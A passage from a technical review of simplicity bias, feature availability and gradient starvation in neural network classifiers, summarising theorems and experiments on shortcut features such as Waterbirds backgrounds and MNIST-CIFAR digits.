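However, this network is a somewhat unfair test of the slab. It has no bias terms, the constants that would let a unit set its own threshold. If it used only the slab input, it would output exactly zero for every negative example, so it could not classify the data. The two classes are also 2 apart on the linear input but only 1 apart on the slab, although Shah and colleagues say the result holds even when the linear gap is much smaller than the slab gap.

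### A definition that covers more data

Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, proved a more general result for networks that do have bias terms. They define simplicity bias as dependence on a small part of the input when the remainder would also have been useful. Let *Px* be the part of an input *x* that lies along a few chosen directions, and *P*⊥*x* everything else. A network *f* has the bias if three conditions hold:

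- The number of chosen directions is much smaller than the number of inputs.
- *f*(*Px* + *P*⊥*x*′) ≈ *f*(*x*) for any two examples *x* and *x*′, so replacing everything else hardly changes the output.
- A separate network that trains only on *P*⊥*x* reaches high accuracy.

Without the third condition, the definition would also cover networks that sensibly ignore useless inputs.

Their main theorem concerns data in which the features are independent of each other once the label is known. On one feature, all positive examples lie at γ or above and all negative ones at −γ or below. No other feature is linearly separable, but at least one separates the classes perfectly with a nonlinear rule. The network is infinitely wide, has one hidden layer and trains with cross-entropy from a start that lets its hidden units change substantially. If γ is at least 1, training converges and some technical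 conditions hold, the network becomes

*f*(*x*) = [ReLU(1 + γ*x*₁) − ReLU(1 − γ*x*₁)] / (4√(1 + γ²))

Only the linear feature *x*₁ appears in this formula, however many other features could have classified the data.

The proof helps to explain why networks rely on the linear feature alone, a result that surprised Shah and colleagues. A classifier that combined all *d* features would have its boundary much further from the examples, at a distance that grows like √*d*, and theorems about linear networks had suggested that training favours such large margins. Morwani and colleagues start from an earlier theorem that their kind of network maximises a different margin, defined as the network's lowest score on any example when the total size of its parameters is fixed. Putting all the weight on the linear feature maximises this margin, even though it leaves the boundary close to the examples.

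The condition on γ also gives the simplest feature the strongest signal. It puts the linear feature's classes at least 2 apart, while the nonlinear features' classes are at most 1 apart because their values include 0 for negative examples and 1 and −1 for positive ones. The same problem affects Morwani and colleagues' second theorem, which covers very wide networks that follow the neural tangent kernel and requires γ to be at least 7. The experiments of Shah and colleagues are better evidence that simplicity matters by itself, because the gaps between classes were equal.

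Morwani and colleagues also looked for the bias in real images. They trained a network with one hidden layer on the 2,048 activations that a pretrained ResNet-50 produces for each image. For the Waterbirds dataset, they then combined the components of one image's activations along three directions with the remaining components of another's. The network predicted the first image's label 91.5% of the time, close to its normal accuracy of 91.9%. It predicted the second image's label 62.5% of the time, which is no better than chance, since two random Waterbirds images share a label about 65% of the time.

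This shows that the network used only a small part of the information available to it. But each direction mixes features that ResNet-50 had already computed, possibly from both the bird and the background, so the experiment does not show that the network relied on the simpler of the two.

### How extreme the bias is

Shah and colleagues call the bias "extreme", which is a fair description of the results on their own datasets, but they only conjecture that the same holds elsewhere. They built the datasets to contain cleanly separate features, and in most of them the simplest feature was never wrong, so a network could bring its loss close to zero without learning a second one. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) reaches a similar theoretical conclusion, that the network in effect forgets the other features if the simple ones are enough to classify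 the training set perfectly. In its experiments with MNIST digits as the shortcut, longer training did not solve the problem.

Networks that rely on the digit may still represent the other half of the image. Kirichenko and colleagues used similar images, with digits as the shortcut and a harder picture as the core feature. When the digit matched the label in 95% or 99% of training images, a linear classifier on the trained network's last convolutional layer could predict the core feature with close to the best possible accuracy. As with Waterbirds, the bias toward the shortcut was mostly in the final classification layer.

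*Learning an Invertible Output Mapping Can Mitigate Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2022) extends MNIST-CIFAR to ten classes and reports that simplicity bias weakens when training includes a penalty that encourages the network to keep its features recoverable from its output.

In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) trained networks that follow the photograph on the original two-class task. The method comes from a study of spectral dynamics, which is how the singular values and singular vectors of a network's weight matrices change during training. Singular value decomposition splits a weight matrix into input directions ranked by strength. Yunis had found that training concentrates strength in the top few directions, and interpreted these as holding the simplest features.

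The experiment used a fully connected network with four layers and trained it in up to 50 rounds:

1. In the first round, the network trains normally.
2. For every layer except the last, Yunis records the three strongest input directions of the weight matrix.
3. The next round starts again from new random parameters, on the same data. At each step, the method removes from the parameters and their updates any component along the recorded directions.
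4. That round adds three more directions per layer to the list.

Yunis tested each network by replacing either the digit or the photograph with one from the other class while keeping the label. In the first rounds, replacing the digit caused almost 100% error and replacing the photograph had no effect, as Shah and colleagues would predict. In later rounds, replacing the photograph caused errors in more than 70% of images, so the networks were mostly relying on the photograph.

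These networks are consistent with the original finding, since ordinary training still produced a network that used only the digit. They show that the same architecture can learn to use the photograph when the digit is harder to use. The first network's strongest directions detected digits, and those of later networks detected increasingly fine details of the digits, until too little of the digit remained usable. The digit was still just as predictive, but it was less available. However, error on ordinary new images rose over the rounds.

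A linear probe gave weaker support. Yunis combined the middle-layer activations of five networks and trained the probe on them to tell cars from trucks. Its accuracy was 65.1% for networks from early rounds and 69.3% for networks from late rounds, but the late figure has an uncertainty of 3.9 points.

Blocking directions in the weights did not work as well in a larger network. Yunis trained groups of ResNet-18 networks on part of ImageNet and measured how well a linear probe could classify CIFAR-100 photographs from each group's combined features. The probe reached 30.4% accuracy with networks from successive rounds of blocking, against 29.8% with networks that differed only in their random initialization. Representations were about as similar to each other in one group as in the other, and Yunis suspects that the later networks had relearned the same features in a rearranged form.

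## How signal strength and size make a feature available

Shah and colleagues kept signal strength equal and varied only the complexity of the rule. Other researchers have instead given two features equally simple rules and made one feature larger, either as a number in the network's input or as an area in a picture. The larger feature carries no extra information about the label, so a statistically optimal classifier would treat it as before, but neural networks often shift towards it.

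### Pixel count

Wolff and Wolff (2022), in *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, tested the effect of size with ten simple image features: three shapes, three textures and four coloured circles. Each class was a fixed pair of features, such as a plus sign and a red circle, or a blue circle and a wavy patch. They trained a ResNet-18 on five classes at a time. Then they gave it pictures that mixed features from different classes, such as the plus sign with the blue circle, and recorded which class it chose.

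Wolff and Wolff found that the more pixels a feature had, the more often the network chose its class. The ranking reversed when they swapped the sizes of the largest and smallest features. They found no preference for colour, shape or texture when features were similar in size.

That last result does not match Trifeature, where colour and texture covered the same object but colour was the easiest feature to decode from untrained networks and texture the hardest. The ten textures in Trifeature may have been harder to tell apart than the ten colours. Further experiments by Wolff and Wolff suggest this explanation, because the network chose the blue circle's class less often when they varied the circle's hue from picture to picture or moved it closer to green. Wolff and Wolff summarise their results as "signal" minus "noise", but they did not fit this formula to data, and their noise term includes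 low predictivity, which availability is meant to exclude.

Size also affects measurements of reliance. In pictures that combine one object's shape with another's texture, the texture usually fills the whole image, including the background. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet followed texture in 78.6% of the pictures that it classified by either shape or texture. That figure fell to 33.7% when Wolff and Wolff masked the texture outside the object, and to 12.3% when they also halved the object's width and height, which leaves a quarter of its area but half of its outline. The network's parameters were the same throughout, so a test in which features disagree can produce opposite results depending on how large each feature is in the test pictures.

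### Two features with separate controls

Hermann and colleagues wanted to vary predictivity and availability independently. An earlier theory, gradient starvation, had combined the two in a single measure of "strength". Their solution was to generate artificial data from two hidden numbers, *z*ₛ for the shortcut feature and *z*꜀ for the core feature:

1. Pick a label *y*, either 1 or −1.
2. Draw *z*ₛ and *z*꜀ from bell curves centred on *yμ*ₛ and *yμ*꜀. Each has a variance of 1, and within a class the two have a correlation of 0.6.
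3. Turn each number into a list of 100 inputs, *e* = *αwz*. Here *w* is a random direction of length 1 and *α* is the feature's amplification.
4. For some experiments, pass one of these lists through one or more random network layers, which bend it into a more complicated form. The number of layers is the feature's nesting.
5. Add the two lists together to get the network's input.

A feature's predictivity is the chance that *z* has the same sign as the label. It depends only on the mean *μ*. A mean of 1.28 gives 90%, and 1.04 gives 85%. Amplification multiplies a feature's mean and its random variation by the same factor, so the sign matches the label just as often. Two random directions in 100 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so the features hardly interfere with each other.

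Amplification is an unusual way to make a feature easier to learn, because it doesn't make the feature simpler. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, lists many rival definitions of a simple feature, including few linear pieces, low frequency and early decodability. He suggests that these are usually highly correlated because they all reflect how much information it takes to describe the function. Making a feature 64 times larger changes none of these properties. The rule is still one threshold at zero, and a linear probe could compensate with a smaller weight.

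### The formula for shortcut bias

To measure reliance, Hermann and colleagues tested each trained network on a grid of 900 inputs that combined 30 values of *z*ₛ with 30 values of *z*꜀. In half of them the two features point to different labels. The score is

reliance = (2/*n*) × ( |Σ *ŷ* sign(*z*ₛ)| − |Σ *ŷ* sign(*z*꜀)| )

where *n* is the number of test inputs and *ŷ* is the network's answer. If the answers are coded as 0 and 1, a network that uses only the shortcut scores 1, one that uses only the core feature scores −1, and one that uses both equally scores 0.

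The shortcut bias subtracts the score of the best possible classifier:

shortcut bias = reliance of the network − reliance of the optimal classifier

The optimal classifier for these data is a weighted sum of the two features, which linear discriminant analysis, a standard statistical method, can find. When the predictivities are 90% for the core feature and 85% for the shortcut, the weights are proportional to *μ*꜀ − 0.6*μ*ₛ ≈ 0.66 for the core and *μ*ₛ − 0.6*μ*꜀ ≈ 0.27 for the shortcut. On the test grid, these weights give a reliance of about −0.67.

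A network that used both features equally would therefore have a shortcut bias of about 0.67, although it would not favour the shortcut. The switching point is where reliance, not bias, crosses zero.

### Effects of amplification, depth and nonlinearity

The standard network in these experiments was fully connected, eight layers deep and 128 units wide. Hermann and colleagues trained it on 3,200 examples with the core feature's predictivity fixed at 90%, and averaged the results over ten runs. When both features were 90% predictive, the networks favoured the one with the larger amplification. When the shortcut was amplified enough, they favoured it even if it was less predictive than the core feature. The pattern was similar when the correlation between the features was 0.4 or 0.8 instead of 0.6.

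Deeper networks were more biased toward the shortcut. In this comparison, the shortcut was 85% predictive and was amplified 64 times as much as the core feature. Every network trained for 100 passes through the data, so the deeper ones may have been at a different stage of learning when training stopped.

The bias also depended on the activation function, the operation each hidden unit applies to its total input. When the features were equally predictive, networks with two hidden layers were more biased with ReLU or tanh (an S-shaped function) than with a linear activation, which leaves the total unchanged. Networks with a single linear hidden layer were nearly unbiased.

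Networks tend to learn an amplified feature first partly because gradient descent changes a weight in proportion to the input that the weight multiplies. The input then multiplies that change again when the network computes its output, so a feature with 64 times the amplification gets 64² = 4,096 times the initial effect on the output. The same applies to linear networks, so they should also learn the amplified feature first.

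A linear network can only compute a weighted sum of its inputs. Hermann and colleagues trained with squared-error loss, and for these data the weighted sum with the lowest squared error gives the same decisions as the optimal classifier. With enough training, a linear network should reach that weighted sum however much a feature is amplified. A nonlinear network has other ways to reduce its error on examples where the shortcut is wrong. For instance, it could bend its decision boundary around individual examples, much as the networks of Shah and colleagues memorised examples.

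Nesting had a similar effect to amplification. Hermann and colleagues gave the two features the same amplification, put both in nonlinear form, and passed only the core feature through extra random layers. The networks were biased towards the shortcut, which took less processing to extract. This agrees with the earlier results on linear and slab features, but each setting was run only three times.

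### Circles, birds and faces

Hermann and colleagues then represented the same two numbers as images. Each image contained a circle, whose colour showed the value of the shortcut feature, and a square, whose colour showed the value of the core feature. Both shapes were placed at random. The circle's area ranged from 400 pixels, under 1% of the image, to five times that.

When the two features were equally predictive, a ResNet-18 became more biased towards the circle as the circle grew. When the circle had four times the square's area, the network was biased towards it even if it was less predictive. Backgrounds usually cover far more of a photograph than the object does, so their size could be one reason networks rely on them.

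The Waterbirds experiments with larger birds and reduced backgrounds test that idea on more realistic pictures. Adding noise to the background or blurring its fine detail also made networks rely more on the bird. Hermann and colleagues trained at least 500 networks for each kind of change, so the results are unlikely to be due to chance. However, the most extreme settings do more than lower the background's availability, because removing all eight blocks of scenery around the bird leaves little background to use.

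The same pattern appeared in CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs labelled for attributes such as hair colour. The task was to predict the label "Attractive", and smiling was the other feature. As smiling became more predictive in training, accuracy rose on faces where the two features agreed and fell on faces where they conflicted, by more than it would for an optimal classifier.

These comparisons with an optimal classifier are less exact than those for artificial data. A ResNet-18 trained from random parameters on 1,200 Waterbirds images will often be uncertain about the type of bird, and it is then correct to give the background more weight. Some of the measured excess reliance on the background may therefore be justified by poor recognition of the bird. The circles and squares have less of this problem because their colours are easy to recognise.

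### The neural tangent kernel

To explain the bias mathematically, Hermann and colleagues used the neural tangent kernel. Suppose that a network trains for one step on a picture *x* and gets the answer wrong by an amount *r*. Gradient descent moves the parameters by *ηr*∇*f*(*x*), where *η* is the learning rate and ∇*f*(*x*) lists how much the output for *x* would change if each parameter increased slightly. The same step also changes the output for any other picture *x*′, by approximately

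*ηr* × ∇*f*(*x*) · ∇*f*(*x*′)

The product ∇*f*(*x*) · ∇*f*(*x*′) is the kernel, *k*(*x*, *x*′). It is large when training on one picture strongly changes the network's output for the other. In an extremely wide network, each parameter moves so little that the kernel stays almost constant during training.

For a linear network, the kernel is the ordinary dot product of the two inputs. For a ReLU network with one hidden layer, Hermann and colleagues use |*x*||*x*′|*h*(*u*), where *u* is the cosine of the angle between the inputs and

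*h*(*u*) = [*u*(π − arccos *u*) + √(1 − *u*²)] / π

They replace *h*(*u*) with a simpler curve, 0.265(1 + *u*)². For inputs of length 1, the three kernels compare as follows.

| Angle between the inputs | Linear kernel | ReLU kernel | Simpler curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 1 | 1.06 |
| 90° | 0 | 0.32 | 0.27 |
| 180° | −1 | 0 | 0 |

A very wide network learns separate patterns of output, called eigenfunctions, each at its own speed λ. On the two-feature data, the linear kernel has only one eigenfunction with λ above zero, and it measures how far an input points towards the centre of the positive class. The simplified ReLU kernel has two such eigenfunctions, the linear kernel's and one that takes equal values at *x* and −*x*.

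### Theorems 3 and 4

Hermann and colleagues then calculate how the network's predictions change when they multiply one feature's amplification by a factor *b*. They compare the new predictions with the old ones using a score γ, which is 1 if the two differ only in overall scale. The sensitivity to a feature, ζ, is the *m*-th derivative of γ with respect to that feature's *b*, at *b* = 1. They count the network as relying more on the feature with the larger |ζ|.

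The two sensitivities are always equal in a linear network (Theorem 3). With a single eigenfunction, changing the amplification can only rescale the predictions, so γ stays at 1.

A ReLU network has two eigenfunctions, and changing the amplification alters the balance between them. Theorem 4 states that the two sensitivities are the same size up to the eighth derivative and first differ at the ninth:

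|ζₛ| − |ζ꜀| = 5670 (*α*ₛ*α*꜀*μ*ₛ*μ*꜀)⁸ (*α*ₛ²*μ*ₛ² − *α*꜀²*μ*꜀²) / (*α*ₛ²*μ*ₛ² + *α*꜀²*μ*꜀²)⁹

Only the difference *α*ₛ²*μ*ₛ² − *α*꜀²*μ*꜀² can be negative, so it determines the sign. The network is biased towards whichever feature has the larger product of amplification and mean, *αμ*. If the two features are equally predictive, that feature is always the more amplified one.

If the core feature is 90% predictive and the shortcut 85%, the means are about 1.28 and 1.04. At equal amplification the core feature has the larger product. The balance tips towards the shortcut once its amplification exceeds 1.28/1.04, or about 1.24 times the core's. A less predictive shortcut needs more amplification to win:

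| Predictivity of the shortcut (core at 90%) | Mean *μ*ₛ | Amplification ratio at which the sign changes |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.28 | 1.00 |
| 85% | 1.04 | 1.24 |
| 75% | 0.67 | 1.90 |
| 60% | 0.25 | 5.1 |

### Limits of the threshold

These ratios do not reliably predict how real networks behave. The theorems cover very wide networks with two layers and a fixed kernel, whereas the standard network in the experiments had eight layers. In ordinary networks the kernel changes as the network learns, which is why *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* uses a different theory. The ReLU formula also includes only the part of the kernel that comes from training the output weights, and training the hidden layer adds a second term.

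A bigger problem is the assumption that examples of the same class are almost identical, so that the covariance is close to zero. A mean of 1.28 gives a predictivity of 90% only when the variance is 1. If the variance is close to zero, *z* almost never has the wrong sign, so both features are almost perfectly predictive. The threshold of 1.24 therefore comes from applying a formula for nearly noiseless features to means taken from noisy ones.

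Hermann and colleagues checked their approximations by fitting kernel models to 50 training examples. Replacing the simpler curve with the original ReLU formula gave the same trend. But the standard deviation in this test was 0.01 and the means were 0.1 or more, so the features still had almost no noise.

The experiments do not test the threshold either. Those on depth and activation functions used amplification ratios of 64 and 32, so far above 1.24 that finding a bias towards the shortcut does not show at what ratio the bias begins. They also measured bias relative to an optimal classifier, not the sensitivities in the theorem.

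The effect in the theorem is also tiny. If the two features start with equal products, doubling the amplification of one lowers γ from 1 by only about 0.0000002, according to the formulas behind the theorem. Even unlimited amplification would lower it only to about 0.9996. Hermann and colleagues take the theory to show that shortcut bias is inevitable in nonlinear networks of this kind. The theory predicts the direction of the bias, but it cannot explain the large biases in their experiments.

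### Common features in linear networks

Lim and colleagues drop the assumption that examples of a class are nearly identical, and find that a linear network can favour shortcuts too. In their analysis, images form clusters, such as waterbirds on water and waterbirds on land. Suppose that the cluster centres are perpendicular to each other, and that a linear network trains with squared-error loss until it can improve no further. Its output at the centre of a cluster then has a size of

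*πm*² / (*V* + *πm*²)

where *π* is the cluster's share of the data, *m* is the distance of its centre from zero and *V* is the average variance within clusters. The correct size is 1.

With *m* = 1 and two clusters holding 47.5% and 2.5% of the data, the output at *V* = 1 is 0.32 for the common cluster and 0.02 for the rare one. At *V* = 0.01, the outputs are 0.98 and 0.71, and both approach 1 as *V* approaches zero. The disadvantage of rare clusters therefore comes from variation within clusters, which the theorems of Hermann and colleagues do not include. Lim and colleagues also show that the disadvantage can remain when the loss function penalises large outputs, so a preference for large margins cannot be its only cause.

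This does not contradict Theorem 3. The rare cluster does worse because it is rare, not because its features are amplified less. The best possible linear rule has the same weakness, so this weakness would not count as shortcut bias when that rule is the baseline.

### Measuring availability in real images

Researchers cannot set the amplification of a background in a photograph, so Lim and colleagues use the kernel to measure availability. They give every image a value of 1 or −1 for a feature, write these values as a list *g*, and calculate

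availability = *g*ᵀ*Kg* / (‖*g*‖² ‖*K*‖)

*K* is a table of the kernel's value for every pair of images. The numerator adds the similarity of each pair with the same feature value and subtracts the similarity of each pair with different values. The denominator adjusts for the size of *g* and *K*. A feature scores highly when it divides the images into groups of images that the network already treats as similar. A second measure, predictability, is the average product of the feature's value and the true label.

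In a test with patches in the corners of handwritten digits, availability rose as the patch grew from 1×1 to 7×7 pixels. This fits the pixel-count results and suggests that the kernel measures something close to what Hermann and colleagues manipulated.

The ResNet-18 results on Waterbirds and CelebA are harder to interpret. Lim and colleagues built a "shortcut label" from a trained network's most common prediction for each group of test images, rather than scoring the background itself. For Waterbirds, the network classified 93% of waterbirds on water as "waterbird", but only 47% of waterbirds on land and 24% of landbirds on water. The shortcut label was therefore "waterbird" for waterbirds on water and "landbird" for everything else. It differs from the true label only for waterbirds on land, which are 56 of the 4,795 images in the standard training set.

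The differences were small. The network's test answers matched the shortcut label about 83% of the time and the true label about 82%. With squared-error loss, the shortcut label's availability was higher by an average of 0.018 ± 0.008 over five runs. With cross-entropy loss, it was higher by 0.015, but the reported uncertainty was 0.045.

The availability measure failed to identify the shortcut in another experiment, where Lim and colleagues made the birds 40% smaller and trained a ResNet-18 from random parameters. This time they also scored a label based only on the background. It had lower availability than the true label, but the trained network's answers matched the background label most closely.

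They explain that the network first learned to call every bird a landbird, which is right for more than three quarters of the training images. Any label that is "landbird" for most images gets a high score for that reason alone. In the standard training set, the true label is "landbird" for 76.8% of images, the shortcut label for 78.0% and the background label for 74.1%. The three labels' availability scores ranked in the same order as these percentages.

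The same imbalance could explain the original results. The shortcut labels for Waterbirds and CelebA were slightly more imbalanced than the true labels, and the CelebA shortcut label counted only blonde women as blonde. A test with coloured digits is better evidence, because its two classes were about the same size. Colour scored 0.098 (±0.013) higher than the true label. But that experiment used a small fully connected network, and colour matched the network's answers better than the digit did, but only early in training.

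The availability score also rose when Lim and colleagues made a shortcut match the true label more often, so the score does not separate how easy a feature is to extract from how well it predicts the label. To compare two features on ease of extraction alone, researchers would at least have to measure them in data where both match the label equally often.

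## How a feature learned early stops others from being learned

A feature that a network learns quickly can also keep it from learning others. With cross-entropy loss, an example pushes less on the parameters as the network becomes more confident in the correct label. Once an easy feature lets the network classify an example with 99% confidence, the example pushes the network to learn a harder feature only a fiftieth as strongly as it would have at the start, even though the harder feature still predicts the label just as well. Researchers call this gradient starvation, because the gradient (the combined push from all examples) now contains little signal about the remaining features.

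### A common feature and a rarer one

Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*. They analysed a network with one hidden layer trained to separate two classes, with two features that appear in only one of them. Every example of that class has the common feature, and a share *q* also has the rarer one, so the presence of either feature is enough to identify the class. Training stops when the network classifies every example of the class with a chosen confidence.

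Their theorem is simplest to state in log-odds, which are log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) for a probability *p*. It assumes that the network starts with more weight on the common feature and that the two classes activate different hidden units. If training stops at log-odds of *L*, an example with only the rarer feature gets log-odds of at most *qL*. The table gives the network's highest possible confidence on such an example, where 50% is a guess.

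| Share of the class with the rarer feature | Training stops at 99% confidence | Training stops at 99.99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91% | 99% |
| 20% | 71% | 86% |
| 10% | 61% | 72% |
| 1% | 51% | 52% |

Rarity alone would have a much smaller effect. In a linear model with one weight per feature, by the time a feature present in every example reaches 99.99% confidence, a feature that appears by itself in a tenth as many examples would reach about 99.9%. The limit of 72% arises because the common feature already lets the model fit the examples that contain the rarer one.

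Tachet des Combes and colleagues also trained a network on photographs of cats and dogs after making the dogs brighter and the cats darker. It classified every altered test photograph correctly, but only 43.2% of the unaltered ones, which is worse than guessing. They concluded that the most frequent feature had kept the network from learning the others. However, brightness is also very easy to extract, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of frequency from that of availability.

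### Features as directions

Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, developed a more general theory. Their first example used points in a plane that formed two interlocking crescents, one for each class. When no straight line could separate the crescents, a network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. They then moved the crescents just far enough apart for a straight line to separate them. The network now used only the horizontal coordinate, and its boundary passed very close to some of the points. Longer training, dropout, weight decay (a penalty on large parameters) and a different optimiser did not restore the curved boundary.

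To define starvation, they use the approximation for very wide networks behind the neural tangent kernel, in which the output is a linear function of the parameters. They build a matrix with one row per training example, which lists how much each parameter would change the output for that example, and multiply each row by the example's label, 1 or −1. Singular value decomposition then splits the matrix into *USV*ᵀ:

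- Each row of *V*ᵀ is a feature, meaning a direction in which the parameters can move.
- The matching singular value *s*ⱼ in *S* is the feature's strength.
- The entry *u*ᵢⱼ of *U* is the weight of feature *j* in example *i*.

A feature in this sense is stronger the larger it is and the more examples share it. It doesn't have to be something a person would name, such as a bird or a background.

The network's response to feature *j*, written *z*ⱼ, is the sum of its scores for the correct labels, weighted by *u*ᵢⱼ. Feature *i* starves feature *j* if

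d*z*ⱼ*/d(*s*ᵢ²) < 0

where the star marks the value at the end of training. In words, making one feature stronger leaves the network responding less to the other. With weight decay of strength λ, the final response is

*z*ⱼ* = (*s*ⱼ²/λ) Σᵢ *u*ᵢⱼ*α*ᵢ

where *α*ᵢ is the probability that the network still gives the wrong label for example *i*. The response therefore depends on how much force remains in the examples that contain the feature.

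Theorem 2 covers two features and two blocks of examples. Each block contains mainly one feature and a small amount, δ, of the other. The theorem states that if feature 1 is the stronger, strengthening it further reduces the network's learned response to feature 2 (d*z*₂\*/d(*s*₁²) < 0), so feature 1 starves feature 2. The second block contains a little of feature 1, so strengthening feature 1 raises the scores of those examples. They then contribute less to the gradient, and the network learns less of feature 2 from them.

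The theorem gives the direction of the effect but not its size, and it assumes that the overlap is small and the weight decay weak. The overlap in Waterbirds is large, since the bird and the background indicate the same label in 95% of the images. Starvation should be more severe there, but the theorem does not cover that case.

### A penalty that removes the coupling

Pezeshki and colleagues' remedy, spectral decoupling, replaces weight decay with a penalty on the network's scores (its logits). The loss becomes

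Σᵢ log(1 + *e*^(−*y*ᵢ*ŷ*ᵢ)) + (λ/2) Σᵢ *ŷ*ᵢ²

where *ŷ*ᵢ is the score for example *i*. In the wide-network approximation, each *α*ᵢ then follows an equation of its own:

d*α*ᵢ/d*t* = *η*[log((1 − *α*ᵢ)/*α*ᵢ) − *α*ᵢ/λ]

The equation for an example's final score does not include the other examples or the feature strengths, so every example ends with the same score for its correct label. If λ is 0.01, that score is about 3.4, and the network gives the wrong label a 3.4% probability. A network that used only a shortcut could not give every example this score, because the shortcut predicts the wrong label in some of them. The final response to a feature now depends on how consistently the feature matches the labels, not on its strength.

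They tested the penalty on coloured digits, where the task was to tell 0–4 from 5–9. They mislabelled a quarter of the images, so shape could predict at most 75% of the labels. Colour matched the label in 80% or 90% of the training images but in only 10% of the test images. Ordinary training reached 23.7% test accuracy, and training with the penalty reached 68.4%. When they removed the digits and left only the colour, both networks scored 9.4%. The penalised network had therefore learned colour too, but its predictions from colour were less confident, so the digit's shape could outweigh them.

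This experiment is weak evidence that the penalty corrects a bias. Colour was the better predictor in training, so an optimal classifier would also have relied on colour. Pezeshki and colleagues chose the settings using the test data, as was usual for this task. They present the result only as a sign that the penalty can control which features a network learns.

The results on celebrity photographs are more persuasive. The task was to tell blond from dark hair, and blond men made up 0.85% of the training images. The penalty raised worst-group accuracy from 40.4% to 83.2%, while average accuracy fell from 94.6% to 91.6%. This version of the penalty had four settings, two for each hair colour, so it may also have compensated for the overall shortage of blond people.

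Starvation can also be useful. If the strongest features remain predictive in new data, a network that doesn't learn the weaker ones is less likely to overfit.

### Strength and agreement

According to Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, a network initially learns the shortcut faster than the core feature if the shortcut's strength, multiplied by 2*a* − 1, exceeds the core feature's strength. Here *a* is the agreement rate, the share of examples in which the shortcut matches the label.

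A small linear model shows where the factor 2*a* − 1 comes from. Let the label *y* be 1 or −1, and let the shortcut *c* be 1 or −1 and equal *y* in a share *a* of the examples. The input is (*y*, 2*c*), so the core feature has size 1 and the shortcut size 2. The model computes *w*₁*y* + 2*w*₂*c*, and both weights start at zero. Every example then has an equally large error, so the first gradient step changes the weights in proportion to the average of the label times the input:

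- core feature: the average of *y* × *y*, which is 1
- shortcut: the average of *y* × 2*c*, which is 2*a* − 2(1 − *a*) = 2(2*a* − 1)

The shortcut gets the larger weight if 2(2*a* − 1) is greater than 1, which means the agreement rate *a* is above 75%. But, as with amplification, the shortcut's size also scales its contribution to the output, which is twice its weight.

| Agreement rate | Shortcut's weight (core = 1) | Shortcut's contribution to the output (core = 1) |
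|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| 70% | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 60% | 0.4 | 0.8 |

At 70% agreement, the core feature has the larger weight, but the shortcut still decides the answer when the two conflict, and it stops doing so only below 62.5%. Fazla and Hashemi's theorem agrees with the last column because it measures a feature's strength by the kernel, which grows with the square of the feature's size. In a toy experiment, they put the sizes into the condition instead of their squares, and report that the model's behaviour changed at the predicted agreement rate. By the arithmetic here, though, conflicting examples start to get worse at a lower rate.

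Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, had already proved a similar result for two-layer networks. Early in training, a shortcut's contribution to the output grows with the square of its size, multiplied by how many more examples of one class than of the other contain it.

With squared-error loss, weights of 1 for the core feature and 0 for the shortcut fit every example exactly. Gradient descent on this linear model eventually reaches those weights at any agreement rate below 100%, whether or not the condition holds, but it takes longer when the agreement rate is higher. At 90%, the slowest part of the error shrinks about 15 times more slowly than the fastest part, and at 99% about 156 times more slowly.

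### A linear shortcut against XOR

LaBonte and Muthukumar studied the same competition in a nonlinear network. In their task, the label is the XOR of the first two of *d* inputs, the third input is a shortcut that matches the label with probability *a*, and the rest are random. They trained both layers of a ReLU network with one hidden layer, using logistic loss (cross-entropy for two classes) and new examples at every step.

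Their theorem, that the network ends up following the shortcut almost everywhere, requires small starting weights, large batches and a share of disagreeing examples, 1 − *a*, much smaller than 1/log *d*. The proof divides training into three phases:

1. Within a very short time, each hidden unit's weight on the shortcut takes the same sign as its output weight.
2. The shortcut weights grow exponentially. By the end of this phase, the network's answer already depends on the third input alone.
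3. For most of training, the shortcut grows more slowly while its effect on the core feature gets worse. Examples that agree with the shortcut have scores of about γ for their correct label, and the others have about −γ. As γ rises, the push towards XOR shrinks roughly in proportion to *e*^(−γ).

The condition on *a* is needed only in the last phase, when the shortcut weight grows in proportion to *a* minus the probability the network assigns to the label predicted by the shortcut. Growth therefore stops when that probability reaches *a*, just as reliance on the background in Waterbirds stops growing at 95%. If disagreeing examples are rare enough, the network does not reach this point in the time it would normally need to learn XOR.

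If *a* is fixed, the network reaches the balance, and some push towards the core feature remains. This push averages 2*a*(1 − *a*) over all examples, which is 0.095 at 95% agreement, compared with 0.5 at the start. LaBonte and Muthukumar calculate that, in a simplified model with one hidden unit, the core feature then grows exponentially and overtakes the shortcut. By their formula, with a starting core weight of 0.01, this takes nearly five times as long at 99% agreement as at 90%, and about 32 times as long at 99.9%.

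LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations with 100 inputs support this. When enough examples disagreed with the shortcut, several hidden units began to learn XOR around step 500, and the network eventually classified both groups perfectly. The units that learned XOR had little weight on the shortcut, while other units kept it. LaBonte and Muthukumar have not proved this for a full network.

### Shortcuts in early layers

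Researchers may be able to find a shortcut before training ends if the network learns it first. Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023) argue in *Beyond Distribution Shift* that a feature that predicts the label only in the training data is harmful only if it is easier for the network than the core feature. In a workshop version, *Shortcut Learning Through the Lens of Training Dynamics*, they call only these easier features "shortcuts". Formally, a feature is harmful to a given model if breaking the feature's link with the label would make the label harder for that model to predict.

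Prediction depth measures the difficulty of an image. At each layer, a simple classifier predicts the image's label from the labels of the training images with the most similar activations. The prediction depth is the earliest layer after which the predicted label no longer changes, so an easy image has a low depth.

To test the idea, they joined pairs of small images, with the core feature in the bottom half and the shortcut in the top half. Both halves matched the label in every training example. After training a ResNet-18, they blanked out the top half and measured the network's accuracy. The images were photographs (CIFAR-10), clothing (Fashion-MNIST), Japanese characters (KMNIST) and digits (MNIST), with two classes from each dataset.

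| Shortcut half (average depth) | Core half (average depth) | Accuracy on the core half alone |
|---|---|---|
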